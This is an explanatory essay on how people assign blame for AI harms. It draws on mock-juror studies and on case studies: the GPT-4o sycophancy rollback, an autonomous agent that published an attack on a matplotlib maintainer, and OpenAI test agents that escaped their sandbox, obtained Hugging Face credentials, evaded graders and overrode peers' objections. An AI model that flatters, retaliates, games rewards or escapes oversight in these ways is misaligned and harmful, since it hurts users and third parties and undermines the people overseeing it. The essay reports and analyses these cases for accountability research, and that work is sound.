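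There are exceptions, and in some of them people blame the nearest human too much. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes. In the survey *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, respondents agreed that the manufacturer was most responsible for technical faults. They disagreed about failures of an autonomous robot, but named the surgeon most often, even though the surgeon had little part in the decisions. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

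### What a jury does with the machine's share

An AI system can't pay damages, so a court has to divide its share of the fault among people and companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how jurors might do this by asking 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a faked kidnapping and a deletion of business data. They first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system isn't a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

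About 36% of respondents had put some fault on the AI in at least one case. Whether they did so had little to do with how human they considered the AI systems in their own lives. By contrast, Minjoo Joo found that people blamed AI more for real incidents when they thought it had a more human-like mind (PLOS, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, 2024). The results may differ partly because Joo's participants rated the system they were judging rather than the ones they used every day.

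Three mock jurors happened to divide the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way at first, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers show what can happen to the AI's 15%. Suppose that the leak cost the victim $100,000, that each defendant pays only its own share, and that the deployer could have removed a 10% chance of such a leak by running a test. The last column shows how much the test would have saved the deployer on average.

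| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays | Expected saving from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | 55,000 | 5,500 |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | 47,000 | 4,700 |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | 30,000 | 3,000 |

(Payments and savings are in dollars.)

A deployer would run a 4,000-dollar test if it expected either of the first two verdicts, but not if it expected the last. Under the last verdict, the AI's presence in the story reduces what the deployer pays to less than its original 40%.

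Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*, and how common it is depends on how it is measured. Of 97 verdicts that had put fault on the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least some of it to the victim or user. But many of those jurors only raised every other party's share in proportion, which is how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who can't pay. In 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), the victim or user received more fault, and the deployer less, than proportional scaling would have given them. The 73% figure is a problem only if one thinks a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer often must for an employee.

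A change in the law could preserve the deployer's incentive to test. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. If the user had no money, the deployer might have to pay 75,000 dollars under the last verdict in the table, and the test would again be worth running. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim would still lose 25,000 dollars for the share of the fault assigned to them.

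### What developers and users stand to gain

Outside court, people can go on blaming the machine, but its maker may still lose customers, even if nobody names the company. The loss is smaller when the public doesn't know who made the system or when customers have no alternative.

The results give more reason to worry about users. A person who tells an agent to make money without asking how will get much less blame for a hack than a person who orders one, so anyone who suspects that an agent will cheat has a reason not to check. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people in charge escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine than to a person. Companies are users too when they deploy somebody else's AI, as the farming company does with Jarvis.

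A company might also try to shift blame by describing its product as an independent mind. Ungless and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when people or companies try to distance themselves in this way from outcomes they are responsible for, and give Air Canada's defence of its chatbot as an example. PLOS warns that AI with human-like qualities may become a scapegoat. The strategy could backfire, because respondents wanted more punishment for manufacturers when a machine was fully autonomous. Ungless and colleagues call for research into when the strategy succeeds.

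### The limits of asking about imaginary accidents

Participants who read a vignette learn exactly what each party did and knew, while real victims have to find this out from news reports, lawyers and statements by the company, which has an interest in what they conclude. In most of these studies, participants also give a single judgement within minutes of reading a few sentences, so the results can't show whether people still blame the machine after a long investigation. The surveys from 2021 were conducted before most people had used a chatbot, and opinions may have changed since.

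The parties a survey lists can also affect how much people blame each one. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which compares blame for owners with blame for property that can act, points out that people who rate two parties together may compare them, and might blame either one more if they rated it alone. People who read a headline that mentions only the car could therefore blame the car more than people who answer a questionnaire that also lists the manufacturer.

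Survey respondents also give up nothing by choosing a severe punishment. Ferdig and Mishra's participants at least had to pay to punish, and people might be less willing to punish a machine if doing so meant months of correspondence or giving up a useful service. Above all, the blame in the vignettes affects no one. The farming company loses no customers and the deployer receives no bill, so the answers cannot show whether blame would make either more careful next time.

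## Changes made to deployed systems after public blame

Unlike the accidents in surveys, real incidents leave a record of what people changed afterwards. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose using public blame to decide what to change. They hold that an AI system can't be responsible for harm because it lacks the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. But they think blaming one is still informative if people treat the blame as *telemetry*, like the readings a remote machine sends to its engineers. On this view, an angry complaint about an algorithm is evidence of a failure somewhere among its designers, its users and the institution that runs it.

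The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. In 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

### Reading complaints as data

Killoran and Park sort complaints into three kinds and suggest a different repair for each:

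| Kind of complaint | Example | What it suggests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People can't see how the system reaches its results | Make the system more transparent and explain its results |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The institution has given the system too much authority | Let people overrule the system |
| Condemnation | "the AI is unethical" | The system has crossed a moral or safety boundary | Fix the system and reconsider the rules for using it |

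A patient's letter could contain all three complaints. If the insurer notices only the first, it may explain the denial more clearly without reversing it. Killoran and Park consider condemnation particularly informative because it shows that people find the outcome unacceptable. However, it is the least useful for deciding which part of the system to change.

A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. The lawsuit alleges that nH Predict had a 90% error rate and that fewer than 1% of patients appealed. If both figures were right, 10,000 denials would include 9,000 errors but lead to fewer than 100 appeals. A company that relied on complaints to find errors would miss nearly all of them unless it accounted for how hard it is for sick people to complain.

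The families also allege that UnitedHealth knew about the error rate and counted on patients not appealing. A company can detect a fault through telemetry, but detecting it doesn't give the company a reason to fix it. Killoran and Park rely partly on liability law to provide that reason, and match their kinds of complaint to the legal duties of designers, institutions and users. Their opinion article does not test whether institutions that sort complaints this way repair more faults.

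A repair after a scandal does not show that blame caused the repair. The company has usually just discovered the fault, and it may also fear lawsuits or losing customers, or have a safety policy that requires it to act. These possible causes tend to occur together, but the order of events sometimes rules one out.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Critics of the company itself included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly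 differed from the ones the company wanted it to have.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Averaging thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can hide serious harm. Suppose 90 out of 100 users give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and 10 give it a thumbs-down, while an honest reply gets 75 and 25. If each thumbs-up counts as +1 and each thumbs-down as −1, the flattering reply averages 0.8 and the honest one 0.5. Training would favour the flattering reply even if it had encouraged the delusions of the 10 unhappy users. A public post that quotes the reply is much more informative, because readers can see what was wrong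 with it and how much it matters.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's launch process had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

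The new prompt changed the model's context but not its weights. The rollback did change the weights behind ChatGPT, by replacing them with the set from before the update. This incapacitated the flattering model by taking it out of service, but did not retrain it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques to steer models away from flattery. If that worked, it would reform later models.

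Most of OpenAI's other commitments concerned its own procedures. It said it would add tests for flattery before release, and would let problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a launch even if the trial results looked good. It also planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

OpenAI discovered the fault in its ChatGPT update largely through public complaints, so there is little point in trying to separate the complaints from the discovery. The company withdrew the update within days, so a lawsuit is an unlikely reason for the rollback. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. However, the trial had suggested that users preferred the flattering version, and a company that looked only at those results would have kept it.

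The withdrawal ended that version's flattery, but Alnasser and colleagues found in 2026 that models in general still tended to defer to users.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer and apologised

The people who criticised GPT-4o mostly addressed OpenAI or one another. In February 2026, people had an unusual chance to blame an AI agent directly, where it could read what they wrote.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a change meant to make the library run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work on its own for days at a time. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project had set that task aside for people new to programming. The agent then looked up his past contributions and published an 1,100-word attack on him.

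crabby-rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a report on the agent's blog, lists the rejection as an "obstacle" and the attack under "Counterattack". It accuses Shambaugh of hypocrisy for getting his own 25% speed improvement accepted while rejecting the agent's 36% improvement. The maintainers later decided the agent's improvement was too fragile to use.

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In a single 59-hour stretch, the agent submitted the code, published the attack eight hours in, and posted an apology within 51 hours of the attack. It left the attack online after apologising and kept submitting code to other projects, but made no further attacks that Shambaugh knew of.

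Language models learn from text in which public apologies often follow public criticism, and writing an apology doesn't commit a model to doing anything else. This is a simpler explanation for the behavior than the one we might give for a person, that they regretted losing their temper but not enough to delete the post. The models in Alnasser and colleagues' study likewise kept their original claim in most of the replies that contained an apology.

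The agent also may not have acted alone. Its operator came forward anonymously and, according to The Decoder, denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. If a person was behind the attack, the same person could have been behind the apology.

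### What the agent could remember

Even if the agent wrote its own apology, it needed a way to retain the lesson between sessions. The operator published SOUL.md, a file that set out the agent's personality. According to the file, the agent would start every session fresh, and its files were its memory. The agent could edit SOUL.md, so a rebuke could have had a lasting effect if the agent or its operator had written it down.

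Some instructions already in the file made this less likely. One was not to "stand down" if the agent was right, and not to let humans or other AI systems bully or intimidate it. An agent that follows this instruction may treat a fair rejection as bullying. Shambaugh thinks the file made such a confrontation more likely, although it contained no instruction to be malicious. Nobody knows whether the operator wrote all these lines or the agent added some of them.

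When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its post, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The operator says this was the only correction. The agent wrote in a comment that it had also received advice to work things out with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes and its operator pays for). Shambaugh warns against relying heavily on this comment, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

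Neither piece of advice explains what was wrong with the attack. An agent told that arguments waste money has a reason to avoid long ones, but not to avoid a short, effective smear. To test whether the correction had any effect, researchers could restart copies of the agent from its saved files, add the operator's message to half of them, and have a maintainer reject their code. A difference in how often the two groups retaliated would be much stronger evidence of an effect than one apology.

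In the same comment, the agent asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its system prompt. An operator can also switch the agent off. In this case, the operator let it run for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh then asked for it to stop. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", according to its profile, and that the operator deleted its virtual machine.

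Public blame is a more plausible cause of this shutdown than of most changes companies make. The operator called the project a social experiment and apparently had no customers to lose, and anonymity gave them some protection from a lawsuit. But the blame influenced the operator, who incapacitated the agent. I doubt the shutdown would deter anyone else. The agent had switched between models from several companies, all of which remained available, and anybody could copy the published file and start a similar agent under a new name.

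### Blame that reached a newspaper's staff but not its software

In the matplotlib case, some of the public blame fell on the victim, Shambaugh. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually from people who had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. This is a problem for treating blame as telemetry, because if an AI agent can write a persuasive complaint, the volume of complaints may reflect how well it writes and how widely people share its version of events.

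The case also led to a second AI error, with a different outcome. The technology news site Ars Technica ran an article about the dispute that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement.

Shambaugh cites this as an example of reputation working as it should. Ars Technica depends on its readers' trust, and the reporter has a name and a career, so another invented quotation could hurt both. The matplotlib agent could be edited, copied or replaced by one with no history. Similarly, nothing the readers wrote would stop the AI tool that invented the quotations from inventing more for somebody else. But the blame could lead the site's staff to check quotations.

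The withdrawal corrected the public record, and the apology showed Shambaugh that someone would take responsibility for the error. The agent that had attacked him posted an apology on the same blog as the attack, but this didn't correct the public record or give him anyone to hold responsible.

### A repair that lasted three days

The largest of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses and had turned off some of their usual safeguards to do so. The agents broke out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

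OpenAI had already dealt with an earlier stage of the same misconduct. Since May, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another messages on an internal service, and some had found ways onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test.

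On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked some of the routes they had used. Tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

Nobody had publicly blamed OpenAI before the July 5 repair, so it shows what a company may do when it discovers a fault in private. The repair was almost entirely an attempt at incapacitation. It closed particular routes but gave the agents no reason to stop looking for others, and they found one within three days.

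Training had encouraged the models to look for ways around restrictions. In one training task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. An agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. If a reward function rewards misconduct, blocking one form of it afterwards does not remove the learned behavior from the model's weights.

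The test made matters worse because the agents had no honest way to succeed at some tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

### Checks and objections that did not stop the agents

Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after cheating to find the answer they needed. They had read that the test's grader would also check whether they had solved the problem in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this led many to keep going to try to pass the extra check. The version of the grader OpenAI was using made no such check, so the additional attacks could not have raised their scores.

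This suggests that the prospect of an audit may not deter cheating. An expected check discourages cheating if the agent has a better alternative, but these agents treated the check as another obstacle to scoring, and some tried to hide from the automatic grader how they had found their answers. Ozer and Nti saw something similar on a much smaller scale, when the prospect of a human audit led one model to prepare an excuse.

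The agents also criticised one another. One suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea. Another told it not to, because the email would cross an ethical line. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical". A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

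Other objections had little effect. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would do real harm, and paused. A different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A deadline was also the most effective way to get models to break the rule in Okamoto and colleagues' toner experiment. Words in the context could restrain these agents, but a stranger's permission could override that restraint, and the agents did not reliably check who was entitled to give permission.

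### Which pressure changed OpenAI's conduct

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and made OpenAI's role public on July 21. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

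Public blame cannot have prompted OpenAI to begin halting the tests, because the public did not yet know the company was involved. Discovery is enough to explain that decision. The wider changes that OpenAI described on August 26 came after five weeks of public attention, so blame may have contributed to them. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

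OpenAI says it made the August changes partly because of the abilities of Astra, a more powerful model it was preparing to release. That reason is unrelated to blame. Direct commercial losses are a weaker explanation, because the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and the company says the incident affected no customer data. California did not sue until November, so the lawsuit itself can't have caused the August changes, though the fear of one could have.

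Few people seem to have thought the agents were malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. His view fits the record, which shows the agents pursuing a test score, and it makes the company that set the test a more natural target for blame.

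### What OpenAI changed

The measures OpenAI announced affect different parts of the problem:

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Locking away the weights of the main model in the attack | Incapacitation |
| Isolating test computers more strictly and limiting their internet access | Incapacitation |
| Rewarding models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Attempted reform |
| Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including from other agents | Attempted reform |
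| Pausing reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Procedure |
| Monitoring the written reasoning of models that use tools in training and tests | Procedure |
| Setting clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | Procedure |

The training pause drew attention because it delayed OpenAI's work, but a pause does not change any model's dispositions. Its value depends on how the company uses the time. OpenAI says it strengthened and tested its security and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on August 26.

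Monitoring raises the chance of detection, which could deter models if it affected their behavior. OpenAI mainly wants monitoring to help people intervene. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using lessons from that incident, so they may be worse at detecting new kinds of misconduct.

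Rewarding a model for stopping is the change closest to reform. Unlike a penalty, it makes the alternative to cheating more valuable. Suppose a task is impossible, stopping earns nothing, and an attempt to cheat earns one point with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Cheating is worth 0.1 points on average, so training will favour it however rarely it succeeds. If stopping earns 0.3 points, training will favour stopping, even without a penalty for cheating.

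The developer has to reserve this reward for tasks that are actually broken. If the model could earn 0.3 points by giving up on any task, it would score higher by abandoning every honest attempt with less than a 30% chance of success. OpenAI says that its graders reward models for *correctly* identifying broken tasks. That requires the graders to know which tasks are broken, but OpenAI set some of the impossible ones by accident.

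The company also found that it could have prevented much of the misconduct with measures it already had. After the incident, it built a test of how often models break into systems outside their task. Running the models with the system prompt and software that ChatGPT's customers use could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary and changed the prompt and software together, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed, but neither change requires retraining. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, one sentence about priorities also stopped all the cheating.

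### Who checked the changes

Almost everything known about these changes comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack on the same day as the company's report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period includes the new message board and the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings that staff missed in May and June or anything the company did afterwards.

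Blame could most easily influence the people who decide whether to act on a warning. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. An outside investigator could ask who saw the June 27 alert, why they let the test continue, and whether anyone had reason to fear the delay from stopping it. The research on hospitals and airlines suggests that staff may answer more openly if the company protects them from punishment for honest mistakes.

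The August account also came too early to show whether retraining had worked. OpenAI was still expanding some of the training and had let only part of its research resume under the new controls. A period without another escape would be weak evidence of reform, since stronger barriers could also prevent escapes. A better test would give the retrained models an impossible task in a sealed copy of the old environment, with its weaknesses still in place. If retraining had worked, the models would report that they could not do the task instead of looking for a way out.
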